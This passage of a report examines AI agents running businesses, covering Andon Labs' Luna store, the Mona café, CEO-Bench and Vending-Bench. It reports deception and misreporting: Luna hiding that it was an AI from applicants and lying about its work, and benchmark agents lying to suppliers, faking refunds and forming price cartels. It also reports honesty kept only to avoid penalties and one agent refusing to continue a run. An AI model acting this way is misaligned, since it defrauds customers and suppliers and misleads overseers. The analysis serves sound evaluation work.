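These errors differ from Claudius's discounts because nobody persuaded the agents to make them. Mona didn't know that the café had no stove, which anyone standing in the kitchen would have seen. An operator could give an agent a list of the equipment, but would have to guess in advance which facts the agent would need, and few people would think to mention a missing stove.

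A more serious failure occurred in June, when John Torous and Jill Noorily, of a digital psychiatry group at Beth Israel Deaconess, tried to buy two mugs at the store. Customers pay by picking up a blue telephone and telling Luna what they want, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty wasn't authorised to accept cash, a card or an online payment. Torous and Noorily then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, but its payment links failed and its instructions contradicted each other. The mugs eventually arrived broken.

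A language model going offline is an ordinary fault, and a shop with a competent adult at the counter should be able to keep selling when it happens. This shop couldn't, because only the agent had the authority to take payment. Letting the employee accept cash during an outage would have solved the problem without any improvement to the model.

### What Luna told job applicants

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It deliberately left this out of the job advertisement, reasoning that it "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant remarked during a call that they couldn't see its face, it replied that it was an AI and had no face. The Next Web reports that Luna offered some people work after a single call of five to 15 minutes.

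Mediafax reports that the two people the agent hired knew from the start of the conversation that their boss would be an AI. If so, the omission mainly affected applicants who weren't hired, some of whom may never have learned that an AI had assessed them.

Luna's reasoning makes sense for a recruiter who cares only about filling the post, and a human recruiter might well reason the same way about an unattractive employer. The monitoring program would not necessarily have caught the missing disclosure, because a program that compares an agent's behaviour with its instructions can flag one only if the instructions require disclosure. The lab could have taken the choice away from Luna by adding a fixed sentence to every advertisement.

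Luna's dishonesty was a wider problem. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that Luna lied about what it had done in the store. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so some caution is warranted, but Moneywise also reports that Luna lied and routinely promised more than it could deliver.

### Seventeen late arrivals

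In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee. The lab believed no AI boss had done this before. Readers can follow the case step by step in the logs that the lab released.

Andon Labs asked Luna whether the store had basic rules for employees. Luna had none and immediately wrote a full handbook. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, dates this to six days before Luna hired the employee. Under the handbook's attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and more lateness after a warning could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory.

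The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. One Sunday, working alone, they opened the store 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes an exchange in which the employee promised to arrive at 10:45 and Luna replied that this was no problem and that they shouldn't rush. The employee clocked in at 11:08.

These replies matter because the policy counted only unexcused lateness. An employee who hears "no problem at all" from the manager has some reason to think the manager has excused the lateness. On a strict reading, Luna's polite replies may have kept those late arrivals from counting under its own policy.

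Luna could respond well to an immediate problem. When the same employee wrote that they were leaving the store during a shift, Luna at once ordered them to turn around, checked the front-door camera, and reported to its "Board" that the shop was open and empty. The walkout was a single event reported in one message, whereas noticing the repeated lateness required Luna to remember many earlier messages that each looked harmless. The clocking-in records already contained the pattern, so a short program could have counted the late arrivals and alerted Luna at the third.

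Andon Labs eventually did what such a program would have done when a staff member asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it, reviewed the record and proposed a documented verbal warning. It said dismissal was not yet justified because there was "no prior formal step on file", but offered to go further if the lab saw a reason to.

The staff member then told Luna that several formal conversations with the employee had already taken place offline. The staff member added that something seemed to go wrong on every shift the employee worked, and asked Luna to consider whether this was "really the right fit", according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, which relays the logs from Time magazine. Luna now recommended parting ways with the employee. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

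Some reports give a milder version, in which Luna had spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training. That is hard to reconcile with Luna's own note that no formal step was on file, and the offline conversations may have caused the confusion. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, but Andon Labs says Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time.

### Who made the decision?

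Andon Labs announced that Luna had "decided to part ways" with the employee, though the lab conceded in a blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), that this was a single event. Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* instead calls the dismissal a human-steered process, and the logs support that description. A person started the review, supplied the fact that changed the outcome, and hinted at the answer. Petersson admitted as much to Time, calling it "a leading question". Time's report, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), made the case widely known.

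The lab's version has some merit. Head offices often nudge human managers into dealing with a difficult employee, and people still say that the manager did the firing. Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would have intervened only against an illegal or unethical decision, and that this one was warranted. If the lab lets every lawful recommendation stand, Luna's recommendation is in practice the decision.

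Luna first recommended a warning, but Andon Labs did not accept this and came back with more information and a pointed question. Nobody tested whether the lab would have accepted a warning if Luna had recommended it again, or would have kept asking. Based on the logs, Andon Labs dismissed its own employee on Luna's advice. As the formal employer, it would presumably also have to answer for the dismissal under California law.

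The human review protected the employee less than it might seem, because the lab had already signalled the outcome it wanted and was unlikely to disagree. Luna's agreement also added little, because it could not check what had happened in offline conversations and relied on the staff member's account. It was probably right to do so, since the staff member spoke for the employer. An outside reviewer might count Luna's recommendation and the lab's approval as two judgements in favour of dismissal, although there was only one.

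The Russian magazine *Profil* reports that *Time* asked the employee for comment and received no answer, so the employee's side is unknown. A colleague, Felix Carson, agreed that a human manager would probably have acted sooner. He also described working for an AI as disgusting and said he was there because he needed a job.

### Replaying the case on seven models

Andon Labs then replayed the dismissal on seven leading models to see whether Luna's recommendation was specific to the model it ran on. It reported that "most models would have done the same".

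The strength of this evidence depends on where the replay started. If each model received the handbook, the attendance record, the report of offline conversations and the leading question, the replay mostly tested whether models agree with a manager who has made his wishes fairly clear. Claudius gave in to customers so readily that agreement would be expected here too. Such agreement would be good evidence that the recommendation was not specific to Opus 4.8, but weak evidence that any of the seven models would have dismissed the employee on its own initiative.

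A more informative replay would begin on the employee's first day and have each model handle the messages as they arrived, with the handbook in its memory for half of the runs. It would also use two versions of the final question, one neutral and one in the staff member's words. If the share of dismissals fell sharply under the neutral wording, the person who wrote the question would have had more influence than the model. Each version would need many runs, because a single run can't show whether a model recommends dismissal every time or only six times in ten.

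The result also bears on a common proposal for oversight, having a second model check the first. If most of the seven models reach the same conclusion from the same file, a second model would probably have approved this dismissal too, even if the file contained a mistake.

A later incident suggests that newer models alone won't fix the underlying problem. In July an employee told Luna that they would be half an hour late, stopped replying, and opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on the newer Claude Fable 5, logged "no issue" and told the employee not to stress. LobsterBlog, commenting on the lab's four-month study of its AI bosses, counts 27 late arrivals that received the same reassurance.

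Luna and Mona are kind managers in some ways. Luna, for example, grants time off generously. But a friendly manager with a poor memory can still be a bad employer. Mona's barista told the news agency AFP that the agent messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to buy supplies with his own money, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. A manager's forgetfulness helps employees who are late but harms those who have booked a holiday.

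### The store's accounts

The store, Andon Market, had $100,000 in March and $61,186 five months later, according to The Indian Express, citing Time. In September, etailment, drawing on two other German outlets, reported that the store had just over $60,000 left and about $20,000 in revenue, and that Andon Labs has to pay Anthropic about $20,000 in fees for the model.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the store's costs. The balance fell by about $38,800. If the store's revenue went into the same account, the account must have paid out about $58,800. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and wages for two full-time workers would add about $34,700 if each earned $20 an hour for a 40-hour week. With model fees, the total is more than $92,000, excluding any stock Luna bought.

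| Costs paid from Luna's account | What remains for stock, decoration and everything else |
|---|---|
| Rent, wages and model fees | $33,400 short |
| Rent and wages | $13,400 short |
| Rent and model fees | $1,300 |
| Rent only | $21,300 |
| Wages only | $24,100 |

Luna fitted out a shop, commissioned a mural and filled the shelves, so the first three rows are all but impossible. The account could have paid the rent or the wages but hardly both, and it couldn't have paid both the rent and the model fees. Andon Labs signed the lease, employs the staff and owes Anthropic the fees, so it probably pays some of these bills directly. In that case, the store has lost more than the fall in Luna's balance shows. All three costs minus revenue come to a loss of about $72,000, nearly twice the reported decline, plus whatever Luna spent on goods and decoration.

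Mediafax reports that the budget proved too small and that Luna applied for a loan and got it, while the summary of Bloomberg's report mentions only the application. A loan would make the account balance look healthier than the business. A rent-free period at the start of the lease would explain part of the gap in the other direction. Nobody outside the lab can tell which explanation is right without a breakdown of the account's transactions.

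The store clearly sells too little. Revenue of $20,000 over five months is about $130 a day, while the rent alone is about $250 a day. Luna calculated early on that it needed about $500 a day to break even, but that estimate looks too low. If Luna sells goods for twice what they cost, $500 of sales leaves $250, which covers only the rent. The estimate makes more sense if Luna assumed that somebody else was paying the staff.

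In April Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report by the local news site SFGATE, which found no customers and nothing useful on sale. Luna's pricing probably hurt sales, since it charged $48 for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history book that normally sells for $25.

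### The café after the novelty

Andon Café opened on 18 April and did well at first, drawing between 50 and 80 curious customers a day, AFP reported. When The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) covered the café in May, it had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, mostly because of one-off setup costs. If those sales cover about three weeks, the café was taking around $270 a day, or roughly the price of one coffee per customer.

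In November, however, the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days Mona's model costs matched or exceeded revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). There may have been more customers than purchases, since friends may pay together, but trade had clearly collapsed. Many of the early visitors had come to see the AI and had little reason to return.

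Luna had described this danger in April in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the store's website. It wrote that curiosity about AI would not sustain a three-year lease, and that quality would have to bring people back. An agent can evidently explain a business problem well and still fail to solve it, as Claudius did with staff discounts.

In both businesses, the model now costs about as much as customers spend. Luna's fees come to roughly $4,000 a month, which is probably less than a store manager would earn in San Francisco. A shop with these sales couldn't afford a human manager either. The fees would matter less if sales grew, provided the fees didn't rise in step with the number of customers who want to talk to the agent.

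### Petersson's forecasts

Petersson thinks AI can already run simple businesses, and his best example is the office shop. He told Business Insider that AI will run companies completely and employ people. He told Time that many people may have an AI boss very soon, because AI will be able to create a lot of value but will still need human hands. His co-founder Axel Backlund is "quite sure" that AI will be capable of management. In September the lab announced it was opening up its platform, so others may soon try this too.

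The accounts don't support the claim for shops of this kind. Luna has shown that an agent can open a store: it found contractors, stocked the shelves and eventually hired people who turned up for work. But its only instruction was to make a profit, and it is still far from making one.

It is harder to say how much of that is Luna's fault. The office shop had a captive market of well-paid staff and no lease to pay for. Andon Market has to find $7,500 a month from passers-by while competing with online retailers, and many human shopkeepers would have failed there as well. A fair test would give a person the same budget, lease and five months. However, Luna chose the goods and set the prices, which are the decisions a small shop depends on most.

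Success would also make Luna's job harder. The store would need nearly four times its present sales to reach its own break-even figure, and that would bring more calls, deliveries, complaints and shifts to fill. Vendo, the lab's conference-buying agent, lost track of several requests when the Fortune journalists sent it dozens at once, and Luna lost its rota in a shop with two employees. An agent's record in a nearly empty store is therefore weak evidence of how it would manage a busy one.

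Petersson attributes the losses partly to the way Luna manages people, and suspects that a less indulgent manager would help reduce them. More ruthless models earned more in the lab's tests, according to etailment. This worries Petersson, who told Time that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that if such models could also fire people, the result might be a future that "humans don't want to live in".

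In this store, though, ruthlessness would have saved very little. Sales of $130 a day come to about $16 an hour over an eight-hour day. Even if each of the 17 late arrivals had kept the shop shut for a full hour, and most surely didn't, the lost sales would have been less than $300, or a little over one day's rent.

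## Simulated companies: CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench

Researchers can restart a simulated company from the same position as often as they like, with a different model or no model. They can't do this with Luna's shop in San Francisco to find out how much of its loss was bad luck. Researchers have built many simulated companies. *AutoVend* (2026), one of the newest, lists simulated online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket. CEO-Bench, from Princeton University, compares agents with a rule-based baseline, a fixed hand-written strategy that uses no language model. Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, covers more recent models, and the lab reads its agents' messages to suppliers and rivals as well as counting their money.

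### A startup with hidden customer preferences

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional firm that sells monthly software subscriptions. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. Its score is the cash it holds after 500 simulated days, and the run ends early in bankruptcy if cash falls below zero.

The agent can take any number of turns in each simulated week, writing short programs that can call any of 34 tools. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund development and support, rent server capacity, commission market research, negotiate with corporate customers and post on social media. To check how the company is doing, it queries a database of 19 tables, which includes orders, subscriptions, support tickets and the cash ledger.

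Customers belong to 26 groups, and each customer has a hidden budget and quality standard, the latter rising with the price. The database shows the agent who subscribed, cancelled or complained, but not how satisfied customers are or what they would have paid. Some groups stay invisible until the agent pays for research. Spending also takes time to work, since a research project costs money immediately but improves the product by an uncertain amount on an uncertain date.

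Meanwhile, rivals occasionally launch something better, which raises every customer's standards. Some of these increases are random, but a rival can also copy 20 to 50% of the general improvements the agent has built up. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder to copy.

### Following one price change

The simulation updates the company's cash each day by adding payments from subscribers whose bills fall due that day and income from advertisements inside the product, then subtracting the day's costs. Those costs cover server capacity, the computing that customers use, support, development, research and the company's own advertising.

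Suppose 1,000 customers pay $25 a month and the agent raises the price to $30. The company's cash doesn't change that day, because customers pay only when their monthly bill falls due. But each customer immediately expects higher quality. When the bill arrives, the simulator checks whether the new price is within the customer's budget and whether the product is good enough at that price. Customers switch if they find another of the company's plans better value, and cancel if they find no plan acceptable.

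If the increase drives away one customer in ten, 210 of the about 233 customers due to be billed in the first week stay and pay $30, so the company takes in $6,300 instead of $5,833. An agent that checks its database that weekend will probably conclude that the increase worked. Revenue for the full month also seems to support that conclusion, at $27,000 instead of $25,000.

The remaining customers are less satisfied, though, and both their dissatisfaction and each cancellation hurt the company's reputation. The same advertising then brings in fewer new customers, and the damage can spread to related groups. If the company used to lose and gain 100 customers a month and now gains only 60, by the fourth month it has about 819 customers and revenue of about $24,560, less than before the increase.

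The customer numbers are invented, but the order of events follows the simulator's rules. If a rival had launched in the second month, that would also have caused cancellations, and the agent would have had to work out from the same tables how many were due to the price. It could easily have reversed a good price increase or kept a bad one.

### Large profits and frequent bankruptcies

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only three models made a profit in any of their runs.

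| Strategy | Final cash, best run | Bankruptcies | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | not reported | 500 |

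Ranking models by their best run overstates GPT-5.6 Sol's performance the most. Its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so its average final cash was about $3.8 million, a third of its best result. On this record, a single run would be more likely to go bankrupt than to make $11 million. Only three models never went bankrupt, and even their best runs lost between 63% and 96% of the starting money. Thirteen of the 16 models did worse than keeping the starting $1 million would have done.

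Final cash is also an odd measure of a company's health. In its best run, Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base and then lost all of it midway through the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. Only Fable 5 still had a working business in the final week. Closing the company and keeping the cash is a reasonable way to maximise final cash in a simulation that ends on day 500, but most owners would want to know if a decision-maker planned to do this.

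They might also have wanted to intervene. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million partway through a run, yet its best completed run finished with $33,260. A real company's board could have stopped the spending, but NovaMind had nobody above the agent. CEO-Bench tests whether an agent decides well with complete authority and no oversight, a harsher arrangement than most firms would choose.

Fable 5's bankruptcy may have been a refusal and not a financial failure. According to the *CEO-Bench* project page, which Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) published in June, one of Fable 5's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue. The later paper lists one bankruptcy in three runs and doesn't mention refusals. The distinction makes only a limited difference to an operator, because a company whose manager stops answering is in trouble anyway. The project page also reports that in the other two runs,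 Opus 4.8 sometimes answered requests that Fable 5 had refused, so the $12.63 million may be the work of both models.

The June page also lists GPT-5.5's best run as finishing above $1 million, which is higher than the figure in the paper. Whatever the reason for the difference, a model's place in this ranking can change a great deal within weeks.

### What three runs can establish

Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three of its runs, but at 95% confidence this record is compatible with a true bankruptcy rate of up to about 63%. If the chance of bankruptcy in each run is p, the model survives three independent runs with probability (1 − p)³, which falls to 5% when p is about 63%.

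The same reasoning applies to the models that failed every time, whose true failure rate could be as low as 37%. A model that goes bankrupt in half of its runs will survive all three one time in eight, and fail all three equally often. Other evidence can narrow down a model's failure rate. Grok 4.20, for instance, never lasted beyond day 59, so its three failures probably weren't just bad luck. But Fable 5's single bankruptcy and GPT-5.6 Sol's two are almost no evidence that Fable 5 fails less often, because the exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 91% after one failure in three runs, and from about 9% to 99% after two.

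To show at the same confidence that an agent goes bankrupt less than 5% of the time, a tester would need 59 runs without a bankruptcy. Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees, so 59 runs would cost roughly $15,700. A firm about to give an agent a million dollars could easily afford that, though it would be a lot for a university group testing 16 models.

More runs of the same kind still wouldn't be enough, because Chen and colleagues used one random seed, 42, throughout. A simulator generates its chance events from the seed, so with the same seed, an agent that repeatedly commissions market research always discovers the same new customer groups in the same order, whatever else it does. The three runs therefore show how much a model's results vary within one version of the market, but not what happens if demand collapses early or a rival launches at a worse moment. A strategy may have suited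 seed 42 by luck, and more runs with that seed would make its success look like skill.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), another simulated startup, tests each of 12 models on three seeds, each of which produces a different market. This is better evidence of how the models cope with varied conditions, though three markets are still very few. A thorough test would combine the two designs, with perhaps ten runs in each of ten markets, and report how often the agent went bankrupt in each market.

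### A baseline with 24 attempts

The rule-based baseline followed a simple strategy and beat every model. It charged $12, $25 or $55 a month, depending on the plan, and never changed its prices. It concentrated on one customer group, spent $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group, and advertised to it for $750 a day from day 20. It adjusted server capacity to recent use and would have stopped most optional spending if cash had dropped to $100,000. It did no market research and did not negotiate with corporate customers.

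A simple plan can thus earn $15.76 million in this market, and models with far more options did not find one as good. But the baseline had two advantages that no real manager has, so this result does not show that a firm would do better with fixed rules than with an agent.

One was the search for the best strategy. Chen and colleagues combined two price lists, two ways of choosing customers, three spending levels and two cash limits into 24 strategies. They ran each one for the full 500 days on seed 42, the seed the agents faced, and kept the best. The result is therefore the best of 24 attempts, compared with the best of three for each model, and the winning strategy was chosen on the same seed used to score it. The typical strategy among the 24 may have earned much less.

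The baseline's other advantage was that it could look up the most effective advertising channel for its customer group in the simulator's own table, and it advertised there. The agents had to infer the best channel from past sales. Random guessing would put 20% of advertising money on the right channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put a larger share on it, but Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put a smaller one.

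The baseline's lead of about 25% over Fable 5's best run is not large given these advantages. A fairer comparison would tune the rules on some seeds and test both the rules and the agents on others, with the channel table hidden from both. The rules might well still win. They would at least be more predictable, and an owner could read them in advance, which isn't possible with an agent's decisions over the next 500 days.

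The result may also be out of date. The paper's newest models are from July 2026 or earlier, so it doesn't cover Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6. GPT-6 Astra earns about 60% more than GPT-5.6 Sol on Vending-Bench, and a much smaller improvement over Fable 5 would pass the paper's baseline. Chen and colleagues estimate very roughly that a company could earn at most $2.2 billion in this market, which suggests the baseline is far from perfect. The figure comes from accounting and no strategy has achieved it, so it is less useful as a target.

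### Weaker competitors and a shorter deadline

Chen and colleagues also varied the simulation to find out what made it hard. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose best standard run ended with $38,166, they reduced the share of the agent's improvements that rivals could match, then removed the rivals' reactions, then removed the rivals. The agent generally did better as competition weakened, and much better with no rivals. Much of the difficulty comes from a market that keeps changing. This is a reason not to test an agent in a quiet month or on last year's sales data, since neither responds to what the agent does.

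In another test, the agents had only 50 days and were told so. No model finished with more than its starting million. Chen and colleagues infer that current models are weak at organising decisions even towards a short-term goal.

That may be true, but the test doesn't clearly show it. NovaMind starts with no customers and customers pay monthly, so 50 days leaves time for only one or two payments from each. In Fable 5's best full-length run, cash had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30 and later grew to $12.6 million, so a company can look terrible in its second month and still do well later. Perhaps no strategy could make a profit in 50 days. It would be more useful to compare the agents with a manager that does almost nothing and pays only for minimal server capacity. If the agents end with far less cash than that manager, they are wasting money.

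### The same model in different software

A firm that wants an agent to run part of its business will probably connect a product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, to the software it already has, rather than build its own harness. CEO-Bench comes close to testing this setup directly.

Most of the results come from a minimal harness that Chen and colleagues wrote. It gives the model a folder on a Linux computer and tools to run commands and to read and edit files. At the start of each simulated week, it erases the record of what the agent has done, leaving only the standing instructions and a memory file the agent writes for itself. They built it after two ready-made harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, failed in early runs to manage the agent's growing history reliably enough to last 500 days.

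They then ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, leaving the models and the company unchanged. Both took far fewer turns per simulated day and made less money.

This result bears on whether a firm can combine existing tools into a decision-maker, because each part was good on its own. The models had produced the two best results in the study, the harnesses are popular products made by the companies that trained the models, and the simulated company's tools worked. Each model still did worse in its maker's harness than in a plainer one, so an operator can't predict how a composite system will perform from the reputation of its parts. The $12.63 million is therefore a score for Fable 5 in one particular harness.

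Chen and colleagues suspect that the coding products stop early because their built-in instructions are written for software engineering. This is plausible, since a programmer should stop once the bug is fixed, but a manager who has set prices should probably also look at cancellations. The products may also differ from the minimal harness in how they store and shorten long histories, which could matter just as much over 500 days. Putting a coding product's instructions into the minimal harness would separate the two explanations. If the agent still stopped early, the instructions would be the cause.

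Under either explanation, a firm needs to rerun its tests after an update to the harness, just as it would after changing the model. The supplier of a coding agent can rewrite the agent's instructions in an update, and a purchasing system built on that agent may then check fewer quotes per order even though nobody at the firm changed anything.

### Vending-Bench and its later versions

Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) before it opened any real shops. Agents ran a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task was easy, but performance often got worse over time, and every model had some runs that failed badly. These failures weren't linked to when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory would not by itself have prevented them.

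Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, is harder, partly because of what the lab learned from its real machines. It gives an agent $500 and one simulated year. The agent searches the internet for suppliers and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. In the Vending-Bench Arena variant, several agents run machines at the same location and can undercut, trade with or make agreements with each other, but each gets its own score.

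GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added GPT-6 Sol at $14,428, Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235. These averages of five or six runs are a much better guide to what an operator would get than a best run, but they are still rough. Claude Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but its balance has a margin of ±$2,094, so the order of those two models is not meaningful.

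Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's benchmark summary, *Vending-Bench 2*. Astra earns about a quarter of that. The $63,000 is calculated, however, and a person who had to answer the emails for a year might earn less.

The two benchmarks rank models differently. Fable 5 has the best single run in CEO-Bench, but Chen and colleagues note that it averages only about $5,700 on Vending-Bench 2, too little for the top ten. Its successor, Fable 5.1, averages $5,422. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three CEO-Bench runs but does respectably on Vending-Bench 2, with $9,619. Chen and colleagues point out that a vending business grows fairly steadily once the agent has found good suppliers, whereas NovaMind needs heavy investment long before it pays off. A firm could therefore choose the wrong agent if it relied on a test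 that simulates a different kind of business.

Model fees also differ more than the scores do. A simulated year costs $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earns 93% as much. Even Astra's fees are small compared with its earnings, whereas the model bill at Luna's shop was about as large as its sales. One difference is that simulated customers don't phone with questions about products.

### Lies, cartels and refused refunds

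The agents' instructions in Vending-Bench 2 state that only the final bank balance counts, and many of the agents behaved accordingly. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018 in early 2026. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it did so partly by falsely telling a customer it had processed a refund and by deceiving suppliers about its purchase history. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that in the Arena it organised a price-fixing agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later.

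The lies to suppliers are easy to check, because Andon Labs can compare an agent's emails with its records. The lab counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This excludes honest mistakes, which are common. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false price, which was 26% lower than what the agent had been paying.

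| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods without paying; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate deliveries; refused most refunds |
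| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about 30 times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers |

Astra, the most successful agent, didn't lie, so lying is presumably not what makes an agent profitable. This is encouraging for operators, who don't have to choose between an honest agent and a profitable one. But operators can't detect misconduct from the score. GPT-6 Sol scored almost as well as Astra, and an operator would have to read its emails to find out that it cheats suppliers.

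Opus 5 has the most worrying legal record. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it fabricated supplier bids while achieving what was then the highest score, and it also proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in every Arena game it played. In a real company, the fines for a cartel could exceed everything the agent earned, and the operator would have to pay them. Vending-Bench doesn't deduct such fines, so an agent that breaks the law looks more profitable than it is.

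Newer models aren't reliably better behaved. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, which Andon Labs published in May 2026, reports that the model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. The lab's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published in June, reports a return to deceptive negotiation, including a plan to make a competitor dependent on Fable 5 for its stock. In the lab's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This difference is not conclusive, since two equally cartel-prone models would differ by at least as much about one time in ten.

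Opus 4.8's reasons for behaving well are also a little worrying. It seems to have declined to collude mainly because it judged that collusion was probably against the rules and might be penalised in the simulation. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that is honest to avoid penalties may become dishonest when it expects no checks, and a purchasing agent sends many emails that nobody at the firm will ever read.

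One objection is that the agents may know they are playing a game and might behave differently in a real business. Andon Labs itself notes that a model can excuse its conduct if it thinks no real person is affected, and TechRepublic warns that the result doesn't prove Opus 5 would act this way in a live business.

The reply is partly convincing, but it shouldn't reassure an operator much. An agent in a real purchasing department also sees only emails, price lists and a bank balance, so it may have trouble telling that its suppliers are real. It's also unclear why believing it was in a simulation would make one model lie when another, given the same instructions, stayed honest and earned more.

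### Suppliers who reward empty promises

Chen and colleagues have a different complaint about Vending-Bench. A language model plays the suppliers, and it can reward promises that a real supplier would ignore. If an agent offered to buy 10,000 cans next year in return for 30% off today, a human wholesaler would want a contract or a deposit, and would notice when the large orders never came. A language model may agree because the offer resembles emails that get discounts.

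This could distort the scores quite badly. Andon Labs says getting good purchase prices is one of two traits that the top models tend to share, and some models do it by negotiating persistently. If the suppliers are gullible, good agents may outscore mediocre ones partly because they are better at persuading a language model. The second version made some suppliers dishonest, but that doesn't remove the problem, since a supplier that tries to overcharge can still believe a false quote. The soda supplier that matched an invented price may be an example of this gullibility, although human suppliers also match competing offers they can't verify.

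CEO-Bench avoids this by having corporate customers negotiate by formula. A customer's highest acceptable price depends on the product's quality and the customer's budget. If the agent's offer is too expensive, the customer counters with a lower figure, moves towards that maximum in later rounds, and stops replying after a set number of rounds. With a maximum of $50, for example, a customer might offer $30, then $40, then $45. The agent can't raise the maximum through persuasion or lies, as it might with a real negotiator, so the formula also removes the setting in which Vending-Bench revealed the most misconduct. An operator who wants an agent that both earns money and treats suppliers honestly needs evidence of both.

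Andon Labs could combine them by letting a language model write the supplier's emails while a fixed rule sets the supplier's minimum price and grants volume discounts only after the agent has paid for the volume. If the models still ranked in the same order, the objection would be much weaker.

Andon Labs has also begun testing models outside simulations. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and run them with real customers. Eight of the businesses on the benchmark's page had made 11 sales in total, and all eight had lost money.

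## Teams of agents in company roles

In CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench, a single agent ran the whole business. Human companies divide such work, and many developers copy them by giving agents job titles such as chief executive, engineer and tester. Dividing the work could improve a company's decisions by letting agents investigate separate questions at the same time and catch each other's mistakes. In experiments, working in parallel has improved results on some kinds of task, but agents have so far been unreliable at checking each other.

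### Three ways to connect agents

Suppose a firm is considering a new packaging supplier. Agent A examines the supplier's prices, agent B its delivery times and agent C its contract. The firm could connect the agents in any of these ways, where the arrows show which agent sends messages to which.

| Arrangement | Links | What passes along them | Where an agent could catch an error | How an error spreads |
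|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | A → result, B → result, C → result | Finished findings | Nowhere | Straight into the result |
| Lead agent | lead ⇄ A, lead ⇄ B, lead ⇄ C | Instructions one way, findings the other | At the lead, when findings arrive | From the lead's instructions to every worker |
| Debate | A ⇄ B, B ⇄ C, C ⇄ A | Opinions and reasons, over several rounds | At any other agent | From a persuasive agent to the rest |

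Suppose B misreads a delivery time of ten weeks as ten days. If the agents work independently, the software pastes B's ten days next to C's summary of a contract that promises ten weeks, and no agent compares the two. A lead agent receives both findings and can tell B to check again. But if the lead had told the workers that the supplier delivers in ten days, all three would start from that mistake. In a debate, C can object directly, though it may also accept B's figure.

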